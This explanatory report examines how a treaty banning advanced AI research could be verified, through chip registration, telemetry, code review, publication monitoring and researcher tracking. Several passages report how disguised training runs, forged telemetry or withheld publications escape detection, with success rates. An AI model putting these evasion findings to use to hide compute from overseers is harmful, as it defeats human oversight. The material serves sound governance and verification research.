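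The proposed timetable allows more time for smaller clusters, which are harder to find. States would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters between 16 and 100 would take two years. Satellites and electricity records can't reveal clusters that small, so the authorities would rely on mandatory declarations, sales records, surveillance of the black market and offers to buy chips or store them with subsidised electricity. They would also buy broken chips so that nobody could repair and use them. Such offers should appeal to a start-up with spare hardware, but probably not to someone who wants the chips for banned research.

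Monitoring may get easier over time. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to search for chips sold before the treaty. Most AI chips have a working life of a few years, so the hidden stock would gradually shrink. Better training methods would counteract this by letting each surviving chip do more.

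None of this covers the smallest clusters. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed fewer than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no mechanism that could reliably find all clusters of that size. He did not study the question in depth, but eight chips is less than a tenth of the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten found no distinguishing feature left. The draft would also allow people to own that many chips.

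### Gaming cards and rented chips

Consumer graphics cards are harder to track than AI chips because shops sell them to the public for gaming. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis. The draft treaty measures the computing capacity of any type of chip, so enough gaming cards together would count as a cluster. But it calls only for "reasonable efforts" by states to monitor sales, starting above one H100-equivalent, and the timetable lists registration of single chips as "never". One H100 could repeat all the published experiments behind the transformer in about 28 hours.

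Researchers who rent chips over the internet are easier to detect. They leave an account and a payment record, and under the treaty the chips would sit in a monitored facility. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, note that a tenant controls only the programs it runs, while the cloud company controls the machine and can read the chip's sensors directly. Cloud companies already offer tools that detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining in a similar way.

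A tenant could split a large training run between several companies to stay below a reporting limit. Investigators could piece the parts together only if each company could recognise training on its own chips. A small experiment is already below the limit, so there is no need to split it.

### Reading a chip's work from its power draw

During inference, when a finished model answers a question, the chip passes data forward through the network. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each number in the network contributed to the error, and an optimiser step, which corrects the numbers. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

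Rahman and Tajdari used this difference to detect training, based on nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, from a laptop graphics card to the B200, a successor to the H100. Their classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

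They then disguised training in 20 different ways. When the training used several chips, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it, even if the classifier had not been trained on that disguise. On single chips it caught about 94% on average, and as little as 43% when the person disguising the work could study an earlier version of the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari call the single-chip case much less important. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop the training of frontier models, but the single-chip case may matter most for a research ban.

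An owner who controls the chip's software could also forge the readings or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of an H200, another Nvidia chip. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. Training was recognisable because power draw dips briefly when the optimiser updates the model's weights, as the chip then spends much of its time waiting for memory. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. The disguise that was hardest to detect escaped in 12% to 52% of cases, but after they added a rule that looks for the dip, they caught it in at least 98%.

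Inspectors can use other signals when they can trust neither the chip nor its owner. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes measuring how fast a chip computes and moves data in memory, though these measurements have no cryptographic guarantee.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current a chip draws during permitted work and used a monitor to flag anything that looked different, rather than teaching a program to recognise training. The monitor caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, the shortest of which lasted 5.1 seconds. Half the alarms came within three seconds.

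This approach depends on a good initial recording. If inspectors leave out a type of permitted work, the monitor may raise alarms almost constantly, but they will at least know that something is wrong. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and raise no alarm. Kimpson tested only one chip with a small model, and the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if monitoring 10,000 chips produced false alarms equally often per chip, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour.

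Even a perfect detector of training could not distinguish banned research from legal training, because the treaty allows anyone to train a model below 10²² FLOP. A researcher testing a new optimiser and a hospital training a model to read scans both run forward passes, backward passes and corrections. To protect privacy, Rahman and Tajdari chose readings that reveal nothing about the model or its data, so their classifier can't tell the two apart.

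Some banned research would hardly look like training. A quarter of the innovations in Barnett's study needed almost no computing, because their inventors only had to time a rearranged calculation. Research on how finished models answer questions consists of inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that much of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, is also inference. Scher accepts that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be hard to enforce by classifying what chips do.

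The detectors would be more useful under a stricter rule that required declared facilities to register every training run, however small. An alarm would then point to an unregistered run, and inspectors could ask to see the code.

### Checking the code of larger runs

The draft treaty already requires a code review for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher considers this kind of review especially valuable, because a group that finds a better method on a few hidden chips may still want a large, monitored cluster to make full use of it. The review would go as follows:

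1. Before the run, the inspectors compare the submitted code with the approved list. They also see the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and they can agree in advance to small changes that the developer may make during the run.
2. The American and the Chinese inspectors can each refuse approval or ask for changes.
3. During the run, the inspectors can request saved copies of the partly trained model, and the treaty's technical body can order a pause if it shows worrying abilities. They can also have parts of the work run again, to confirm that the chips ran the code that they approved.
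4. Afterwards, they can test the finished model. An unexpectedly capable one may be a sign of a hidden method, but nobody can predict capabilities well enough for this to be proof.

The inspectors only have to notice that a run uses a method that isn't on the list. They don't have to find the secret laboratory that developed it or understand why it works. Someone who secretly discovered a better optimiser would have to show it to the inspectors or leave it out of the run. This could deter companies in particular, since a secret method is worth much less to a company that can't use it in its largest permitted models. Reviewing large runs also makes sense because there is evidence that many ideas prove useful only at scale.

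Confidentiality is a serious obstacle, because the code and data are among a developer's most valuable secrets and the inspectors work for rival states. The draft would let inspectors examine the material only at the facility, log who looked at what, and forbid them to remove data or storage devices. But it also requires the technical body to share information about declared runs with the American and Chinese governments. If a review caught a banned method, both governments could therefore learn it.

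Scher suggests having a program read the code, with human inspectors seeing it only when necessary. Both governments would have to trust the program. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose small "trusted clusters", which both sides would physically secure and use to check samples of the declared work. Devices that both sides had inspected could also record the data passing between the developer's chips and compare it with the declaration.

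Engineers have yet to build or properly test much of this equipment. Baker and colleagues were also considering larger runs, which use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which the treaty prohibits training outright. The runs the treaty allows are much shorter. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in under three hours, so inspectors could have eight runs a day to check at a single facility.

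Some improvements would be hard to recognise in the code. In a submitted program, the Chinchilla correction would appear only as a smaller network and a larger dataset. To catch it, the approved list would have to specify the ratio of network size to data as well as the permitted techniques. Better data would also be hard to detect, because inspectors would receive the finished dataset and might never see how it was selected. Scher writes that tools for confirming which data trained a model need more research, and that prohibited improvements in data may be hard to define in an agreement. If data accounts for most of the recent progress in pre-training, as some evidence suggests, this is a large gap.

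### When the training stays hidden too

The review covers only declared chips, and Scher acknowledges that it can't stop a group that both discovers a method and trains with it in secret. Such a group could reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP in 117 days with 100 H100s, which would cost about $3 million at 2025 prices. With 1,000 H100s, it would take 12 days. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find a cluster of that size.

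Better methods could also make large runs unnecessary. Nobody would review the code of a run below 10²² FLOP, so a developer who cut the computing needed to train a model from 10²⁴ FLOP to just under that threshold could train it without showing the method to anyone. This hundredfold improvement would take about four years if methods became three times as efficient each year, or two years at Epoch AI's tenfold rate, provided the gains held in smaller runs. Improvements in how finished models answer questions may need no training run at all.

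In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the review threshold for up to 30 days, and the United States and China could agree to keep it at the lower level. Inspectors would then have more runs to review. They would also have to find smaller clusters, since 16 H100s can already reach the current threshold in about a week.

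## What do papers and public code reveal?

Satellite images and power company records would reveal almost nothing about a researcher who finds a better training method on eight chips. But most researchers want others to know what they have found, and their careers depend on posting papers, sharing code and giving talks. Anyone who kept doing this under a ban would give inspectors evidence of a violation, usually including a name and an employer.

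For this reason Scher suggests monitoring public AI research, which he thinks might work against people who break the rules openly. Other lists of treaty tools leave it out. For example, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, from satellite images to chips that report their own location, and none involves reading the literature. But that paper is about hidden data centres and unauthorised training runs, not research.

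### From papers to suspects

A monitoring program would download new papers from journals and preprint servers (websites where researchers post work before a journal has reviewed it), along with conference programmes and changes to public code. A classifier would estimate how likely each item is to contain restricted research. Other software would link the items by author, so that analysts could notice, for example, a researcher moving from medical imaging to optimisers over three years. A specialist would then read the highest-scoring items and decide whether to contact the author.

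The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, already works roughly like this. According to *Open Source Analysis* (Pabian, Renda and Cojazzi, 2018), the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1990s first showed that the agency needed new tools. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which states disclose more of their nuclear activities. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) describes how the agency's software continuously collects material from the web for analysts to review and label. *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration* (Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki, 2009) reports that, at the time, search filters went through thousands of items a day, analysts read hundreds of them, and the agency compiled more than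 100 files on individual states each year.

The IAEA learns most by comparing papers with what a state has declared. Under the Additional Protocol, states have to report some nuclear research even if it involves no nuclear material, so analysts look for published work that is missing from the declaration. Patents can give an earlier warning, because inventors often file them before publishing anything (El Gebaly, Schuler and colleagues, 2014, *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities*). A mismatch is a reason to ask questions, and the agency weighs it against inspection reports, satellite images and environmental samples before drawing a conclusion.

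Scher writes that this practice "can cleanly adapt" to AI. Inspectors could probably collect AI papers and code in the same way, but they would need declarations to compare them with. Scher's pre-registration proposal would provide these by requiring high-risk organisations to file their research plans with inspectors in advance. An unregistered project found in a paper would then be a discrepancy, much like an undeclared uranium laboratory. Academics outside those organisations would not have filed plans, so inspectors would have nothing to compare their papers with.

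AI papers are also harder to sort than nuclear papers. Nuclear analysts rely on long search strings that experts have refined. *Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities* (2023), which tries to forecast how the expertise of authors and institutions will change, uses keyword lists for both fields. Its nuclear list includes "centrifuge", "enriched uranium" and "spent fuel", and its AI list includes "language model", "reinforcement learning" and "clustering". Few people write about enriched uranium without working on something nuclear, but the AI terms appear in banned research, permitted research and applied work such as a hospital's paper on summarising patient notes.

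Newer classifiers depend less on particular words. Dunlavy, Bisila and colleagues (2020), in *Topic Modeling with Natural Language Processing*, start from a few documents chosen by experts and look for others on similar topics. Burke and five co-authors, in *NukeLM* (2021), found that a language model classified articles better after extra training on nuclear texts. But both methods sort papers by subject, while the draft treaty restricts research by its effect. Two papers might study the same optimiser in the same vocabulary, but only one might report a large saving in computing.

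Public code can settle some of these questions, because an inspector can run it and measure the saving. It can also appear before any paper does. In 2024, Keller Jordan and other volunteers began competing in a public repository to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. They cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. The contest produced an optimiser called Muon, which spread as code and a blog post. The Chinese company Moonshot AI later used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a very large model. Inspectors who read only journals would have learned of these improvements late, but anyone watching the repository could have seen each one with its date and author.

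### Predicting a project from its authors' careers

Tracking what researchers publish over time could in principle reveal a project before anyone publishes its results. Thomas, Weems and colleagues (2023) tested this at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning based Bayesian Goal Inference Method*. They wanted early warning of nuclear weapons programmes but used a civil test case, Australia's OPAL research reactor. They chose a paper about the reactor's cryogenic equipment and asked whether earlier publications by five of its authors pointed towards that paper.

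The team used software to find ten topics in the titles and abstracts of 270 papers by the five authors. They placed 29,196 papers by these authors and their co-authors on a grid with one dimension for each topic. The papers occupied 603 cells, and each researcher's career became a path from cell to cell. The team picked four cells as possible destinations, one of which contained the reactor paper. For each destination, they took 14 to 18 careers that had ended there and applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain a person's behaviour.

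For a career observed only partway, they calculated the probability of each destination i:

P(i) = Σₖ pᵢₖ / Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼₖ

Here pᵢₖ is the probability of reaching destination i based only on the author's k-th move, and the denominator sums the same figures for all four destinations. After two moves, the formula gave the right destination the highest probability for three of the five authors, the 60% success rate the team reports. After 11 moves, it did so for four. For the fifth author, a wrong destination had a higher probability than the right one almost to the end, when the two became practically tied.

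Five authors are too few to prove much. Someone guessing at random among four destinations would get at least three of the five right about 10% of the time. The researchers also built their topic map from the papers of the people whose careers they were predicting, whereas an inspector wouldn't know in advance whose papers to use. And the reactor first ran in 2006, two years before the paper came out, so correctly predicting the paper would not necessarily have given early warning of the reactor.

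The missing false-alarm rate matters even more for enforcement. All five authors did write the reactor paper, so the test can't measure how often the method would flag someone whose research was heading elsewhere. A later version, *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications* (2024), presents the work as a proof of concept that could help analysts decide what to investigate first.

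Machine learning has already helped analysts with this kind of sorting, though with trade records instead of papers. In a project described in NTI's *Signals in the Noise*, machine learning reduced more than four million records to 50 new leads on possible nuclear smuggling, but people still had to investigate the leads.

### Two thousand false alarms

A classifier for banned AI research would have to find a few papers among a great many. Suppose that researchers publish 100,000 machine-learning papers a year, a round number for illustration, and that 100 of them contain banned work. The classifier has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the banned papers, and a specificity of 98%, meaning that it correctly passes 98% of the legal ones. The results are:

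Banned papers flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95

Legal papers flagged: 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998

Share of flagged papers that are banned: 95 / 2,093 = 4.5%

More than 95% of the alarms are false, even though the classifier labels 98% of all papers correctly. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Case | Papers flagged | Banned papers among them | Share banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 2,093 | 95 | 4.5% |
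| 200,000 papers, still 100 banned | 4,093 | 95 | 2.3% |
| Only 10 banned papers | 2,009 | 9 or 10 | 0.5% |
| Half the violators disguise their work, and the classifier flags 20% of those | 2,056 | 57 or 58 | 2.8% |
| Specificity of 99.9% | 195 | 95 | 49% |

The third row shows that if the law deters nine in ten violators, the classifier still raises nearly as many alarms as before, and almost all of them are about innocent authors.

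Reading the flagged papers would not be expensive. Staff would receive about eight per working day, while IAEA analysts were already reading hundreds of items a day in 2009. If each paper took a specialist four hours, five full-time specialists could read a year's worth of papers in a year.

Most of the harm from false alarms would fall on authors. If errors are independent, a researcher who publishes five legal papers a year would have a 10% chance of at least one false alarm each year and a 64% chance over ten years. That might be tolerable if an alarm meant only that a specialist read the paper. If it led to a search of the author's home or a suspended grant, many people would leave permitted fields as well as banned ones.

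The accuracy figures are also optimistic. Measuring sensitivity requires labeling a set of papers as banned or legal, and experts would often disagree on what counts as a "significant" gain in capability. The draft's exemption for narrow applications makes labeling harder, because a researcher can, perhaps sincerely, present a general improvement as a tool for reading medical scans.

An inspector could resolve some of these cases by testing the method on ordinary text. As the transformer's history shows, that may take only hours on a few chips. But the test would itself be a restricted experiment, and if it succeeded, the inspector would have confirmed that a banned method works.

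### When physicists stopped publishing

Researchers who know that someone is reading their papers can stop publishing them. Nuclear physicists tried this shortly before and during the Second World War. Their experience shows that it is hard to get researchers to agree to stop publishing, and that a lack of new papers can itself reveal a lot.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist and refugee from the Nazis, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. When he heard in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, he saw that a bomb might be possible if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split more than one other. Szilard urged his colleagues in New York to keep any results on this to themselves. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!", as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

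Szilard and his friends nevertheless won over much of the field within weeks. Under their plan, physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date of each discovery but delay printing. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Fermi reluctantly agreed to wait. Two prominent British physicists offered support, a group in Washington promised to hold back future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, was part of the plan.

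The French team under Frédéric Joliot refused. Joliot believed in open science and doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as he knew, by two refugees. His team might also lose funding for work on nuclear power if others published first. The French also took an American news release about neutrons as a sign that the secret was already out, though it concerned a different and harmless effect. On 22 April 1939, *Nature* published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, somewhat above the true figure of about 2.5. The report prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments about uranium.

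The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, says that publication then continued freely for about another year, apart from a few papers that authors chose to withhold. One of the withheld results was Fermi and Herbert Anderson's 1940 finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for building a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but he agreed after a senior colleague made the same request. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly, abandoned it and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it.

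In the summer of 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin finally made the silence systematic by writing to journal editors and asking them to send any paper on fission to his committee before printing it. The committee circulated papers by post, released the harmless ones and held back the rest. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement. In March 1946, the *Physical Review*'s editor sent a group of withheld papers for publication, expecting they might draw criticism (APS News, 2024).

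By then, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had noticed the gap. He had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, and in 1942 he searched foreign journals for new work on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet programme's leader, as recalling that the lack of any American reply to Flerov's discovery had helped convince the Soviets of this.

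Flerov's inference was correct, but its effect is less certain. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that Stalin may never have seen the letter, and a profile on the website Scientific Russia says that Soviet intelligence confirmed the Western work before the army released Flerov in 1943. TIME reported that scientific bodies had publicly announced the American censorship, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little research was left to print.

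### Would silence give a secret project away now?

Flerov's reasoning works only when silence would be surprising without a secret project. In terms of probability:

odds of a project after the silence = odds before × P(silence if there is a project) / P(silence if there is none)

Suppose fission papers had a 90% chance of disappearing if a country was building a bomb and a 5% chance if it wasn't. Their disappearance would multiply the odds of a bomb project by 18. The real factor was probably smaller, because the war had also drawn physicists into radar and other work. But fission had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics, so its complete disappearance still needed an explanation.

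A research ban would make it normal for AI laboratories to stop publishing on training methods, so silence would be weak evidence of a secret project. If 95% of law-abiding laboratories and 99% of those with secret projects stopped publishing, a laboratory's silence would multiply the odds that it had a secret project by only 1.04. Commercial secrecy has already weakened this evidence, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep many of their findings private. A company that stopped publishing before a treaty might have done so to protect its products.

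Analysts might still be able to identify individual researchers who join a covert project, but they would need to track people's jobs as well as their papers. Scher and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that tens of thousands of people are able to advance frontier AI. If 20,000 of them stopped writing about training methods on the day a treaty took effect, and 100 of those had joined a covert project, only one in every 200 silent researchers would be working on it. Analysts could shorten the list by looking only for people who had also published nothing in any permitted field, but many of those would have retired or taken jobs that don't involve publishing.

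A state could also keep publishing ordinary research to hide a secret project. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation* warns that disinformation could undermine the analysis of scientific literature, and Parada and colleagues note that generative AI makes false material easier to produce. A normal-looking publication record is therefore weak evidence that a rival has no secret project. Barletta and colleagues make the same point about nuclear inspections, where "absence of evidence" does not prove that a state is hiding nothing.

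### A small team that wanted credit

A researcher who breaks a rule in secret may still want the work to become public. He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to alter human embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines prohibited implanting edited embryos. He began recruiting couples in March 2017, and twin girls were born in the autumn of 2018.

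Quite a few people knew, but none of them alerted the public. They included members of his team, the couples who took part and several scientists in the United States, some of whom had advised him against it. Emails obtained by the Associated Press show that Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018. Mello objected but remained an adviser until the story broke.

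The project also produced consent forms, genetic test results and an ethics approval that Chinese investigators later found to be forged. On 8 November 2018, He's team entered the study in a public register of clinical trials. Antonio Regalado, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, found the entry and reported it on 25 November, just before a genome-editing conference in Hong Kong where He was due to speak. He Jiankui had already given the Associated Press an interview and recorded videos announcing the births. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

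By the time He Jiankui created the public record, he had been recruiting for 20 months and the children had been born. Someone exposed the project 17 days later. A person reading the register every day could have exposed it about two weeks sooner. Monitoring publications therefore let the authorities punish He and warn others, but not prevent what he did.

An AI researcher who wanted recognition could do what He Jiankui did with fewer witnesses. He Jiankui needed embryos, a fertility clinic and volunteers, but testing a new optimiser takes only a few chips, and the first outsider to learn of it may be someone reading the finished paper. Inspectors could still identify the author, question collaborators and trace where the computing came from. But readers would already have the method, so a successful investigation would do far more to deter other researchers than to stop the method from spreading.

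Publication monitoring is most useful against people who publish out of conviction or carelessness, or because they didn't realise that their work was restricted. It will miss anyone who uses a discovery privately, and many who describe general research as a narrow application. The covert state project that Scher and colleagues discuss would publish nothing. But scattered academics rely heavily on reading one another's work to make progress, so if monitoring drove them to stop publishing, it would slow them even if it never caught anyone.

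### Review before publication

Inspectors could avoid some of this delay by reading papers before they come out. Scher proposes that high-risk organisations and researchers submit the results of controlled research to the authorities, who would check that the research hadn't crossed into banned work. Automated classifiers could do most of the screening. Nuclear secrecy law is a precedent for the power to withhold results, and Breit's committee shows that scientists can run such a system themselves.

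Breit had several advantages. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, the number of people working on fission was small, and German troops were overrunning France as the letters went out. An AI researcher can put a paper or a program online in minutes without asking an editor. Reviewers would need cooperation from authors and their employers, or else from every website that hosts papers and code.

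Even that cooperation would have to last. Joliot's team feared losing credit to competitors who ignored the pact, and researchers under an AI treaty would have the same worry. Breit promised to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Szilard had suggested paying young physicists who gave up publication, since they had not yet made their names. A treaty meant to last decades could provide sealed records of who discovered what first, but it could hardly allow publication after a few years.

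The burden would depend mainly on how many papers needed a human reader. Spending four hours on each of the 100,000 papers in the earlier example would require about 235 full-time specialists who could recognise a new training method. With automated screening, they would read only the 2,093 flagged papers, but this would delay nearly 2,000 legal ones. Restricting review to high-risk organisations would reduce the numbers further. Code would be harder to handle, because programmers may change a public repository many times a day. Scher accepts that researchers could no longer do high-risk work openly in this way.

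Review would help most with accidental violations. A team that believed it had built a medical tool could learn before release that it had found a general training method. Reviewers could then block publication, though they would know the method themselves. Pre-registration would catch some of these problems before anyone ran the experiment, but Scher notes that researchers often can't predict what their work will lead to.

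Both requirements would also make deliberate violations easier to prove. A prosecutor could point to a missing submission instead of having to show that a paper significantly advanced AI and that its author should have known. Scher writes that, under pre-registration, a violation would mean either that the authorities had misclassified the project or that someone had deliberately not registered it. That reasoning applies only to people who have to register. A researcher with eight chips and no connection to a high-risk organisation would have no plan on file and no duty to submit a paper, unless the rule covered everyone who writes about machine learning.

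## Can watching and questioning researchers expose hidden work?

Inspectors can use papers and code to find only the people who publish. To find anyone else, they would have to watch researchers and ask them about their work. Article IX of the draft treaty provides for both. Each state would set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in fields close to the banned ones, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. The United States and China would also interview researchers, monitor their employment and place auditors in selected organisations. Under the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, an international agency would conduct the interviews, and monitoring would cover researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their jobs.

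### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could track a large share of the top AI researchers because there are so few of them. To estimate the technical staff of the leading companies, they counted the contributors listed for six models, including 470 for GPT-5, 1,135 for Gemini 1.5 and 168 for Kimi K2, and got a total of 2,708 names. They raised the estimate to about 5,000 because Anthropic and xAI don't publish enough detail to count and other companies may also have capable staff. They believe that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Their evidence is a 2025 interview with David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget.

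Their wider estimates are rougher. They put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000 but don't show how they reached that figure. For the hardware industry, they added up the workforces of ten companies, including TSMC, Samsung and Nvidia, and rounded the total of 896,000 up to a million. Most of those employees have nothing to do with AI research. They also estimated that between a few million and tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They based this on the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, and the 4.8 million people who have taken Andrew Ng's online machine-learning course.

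Labour-market researchers have since produced figures for the middle of this range. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) used a looser definition and found 1.6 million AI professionals among 616 million people in a database built mainly from public professional profiles.

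Whether the scheme is feasible depends on which group inspectors question. Suppose they question everyone on the list once a year, and each interview takes four working days of staff time, including preparation, interpreting and writing up. If each employee works 220 days a year, the agency would need the following staff.

| Who is on the list | People | Full-time staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff of leading AI companies | 5,000 | 91 |
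| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 1,300 |
| AI developers in the United States | 519,000 | 9,400 |
| AI professionals counted by Interface | 1.6 million | 29,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge, taken as 10 million | 10 million | 182,000 |

An international agency could manage the first two rows. The shortest list would also cover many of the most likely inventors, since companies produced most of the techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. But it might well have missed some of the volunteers whose public contest produced the Muon optimiser.

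Any list of known experts also goes out of date. In a sample of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, Chinese institutions employed 11% in 2019 and 28% in 2022 (Sheehan and Zhuang, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, 2025). A list from 2019 would have missed many of the people who mattered three years later. University records wouldn't fill the gap, because many programmers start work without finishing a degree (*AI Sovereignty*, 2026). One training institute in Hyderabad aims to train 250,000 AI engineers, according to Interface.

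Some capable people also work where inspectors might not look. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) describes a search among 3 million employees of consulting firms for people who could do machine-learning research. The search began with LinkedIn résumés, followed by a work trial of several days. A monitoring agency couldn't give millions of people such a trial, so it might not learn that a newcomer had talent until the newcomer made a discovery.

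### What job records can show

A large secret project has to recruit, and its recruits may leave their jobs, move house and stop appearing at conferences. A government can check payroll, tax and visa records for these changes in its own country, but foreign analysts have to rely mostly on job advertisements, professional profiles and university websites.

Public information can be enough to track well-known researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up all 100 researchers of Chinese origin in the 2019 conference sample who were then working at American institutions, and found where every one of them worked six years later. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi K2.

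This is encouraging for anyone who wants to track a few hundred experts, but these people had published at a top conference and had no reason to hide. Knowing someone's employer also reveals little about their work. Forty-one of the 100 worked at American companies, where the same person can run both banned and permitted experiments.

Larger databases are less reliable for individuals. Interface used a language model to sort people by technical role, and the model was right for 80 of 100 test profiles. That is good enough for comparing countries, but an inspector who relied on it could visit the wrong person one time in five. The database also misses people without public profiles and covers China poorly, although other research suggests that Beijing and Shanghai have more than 500,000 technology workers. The OECD's methodological note, *LinkedIn data*, explains that members report their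 own skills, and a researcher who joined a secret project could also leave an old job title in place.

Job advertisements are most useful for detecting organisations that recruit openly, because a covert project would probably recruit through personal contacts. CSET trained a program to recognise AI development jobs and found 331,445 advertisements for them in the United States in 2025. ETO's *Documentation* describes a CSET tool that maps these jobs by state and metropolitan area. Under a ban, a similar tool could reveal a company that was still hiring experts in training methods, or a sudden demand for AI engineers in a town that had never employed any.

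Barnett argues that top researchers are so scarce that a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. If it hired 30 of the 150 people whom Luan had in mind, a fifth of the group would disappear from their usual jobs. But a ban would put many researchers out of work, and 30 more departures would be much harder to spot among thousands of career changes.

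China already monitors some of its leading researchers, mainly to prevent technology from leaving the country. Key AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to travel abroad, as do the spouses and children of some executives, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026). China had previously restricted travel mainly for university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies. In September 2026, it introduced exit bans on technology-security grounds, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

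A government with such controls could easily carry out the employment monitoring in Article IX. The controls would also make researchers less likely to move to a country that refuses to cooperate, which is one of Barnett's worries. But they would do little to reassure the United States, because the Chinese government would hold the records and might be running the secret project.

### The professors who stayed at their posts

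It is hard to find well-documented cases in which staffing records alone exposed a secret weapons programme. Flerov noticed that papers were missing, although he might have learned the same thing by noticing that their authors were missing. A British attempt to track German physicists during the Second World War shows how much investigators can learn from such records and what they can miss.

In an American Institute of Physics oral history, Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist working in Britain, recalled giving the authorities a list of German scientists that began with Werner Heisenberg. They replied that Heisenberg had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and that they had no record of him leaving the country. Horrified, Peierls decided to do his own intelligence work. Each semester, a German physics journal listed the lectures planned at every German university. Peierls thought these lists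 would be hard to fake, because local people would notice if a professor wasn't there to give an advertised course. The lists showed nearly all the German physicists in their normal places.

The lists were good evidence that Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project, because a project that size would have taken many of those professors away from their students. They were much weaker evidence against a smaller effort. Germany did have a uranium project, whose scientists made the mistaken measurement of carbon, and many of its members kept their university posts.

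A team of three AI researchers could be far less visible than a large project. If they kept their ordinary jobs and worked together in the evenings, they would need no job advertisement, payroll, visa or change of address. Colleagues would still see them at work and at conferences. The only traces left would be records of the few chips they bought or rented, their messages to one another and anything they told friends. Investigators would normally look at these only after they had a reason to suspect someone. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large project, but they accept that a few researchers with common hardware could work on a different approach to AI without attracting attention.

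### Paying experts to do something else

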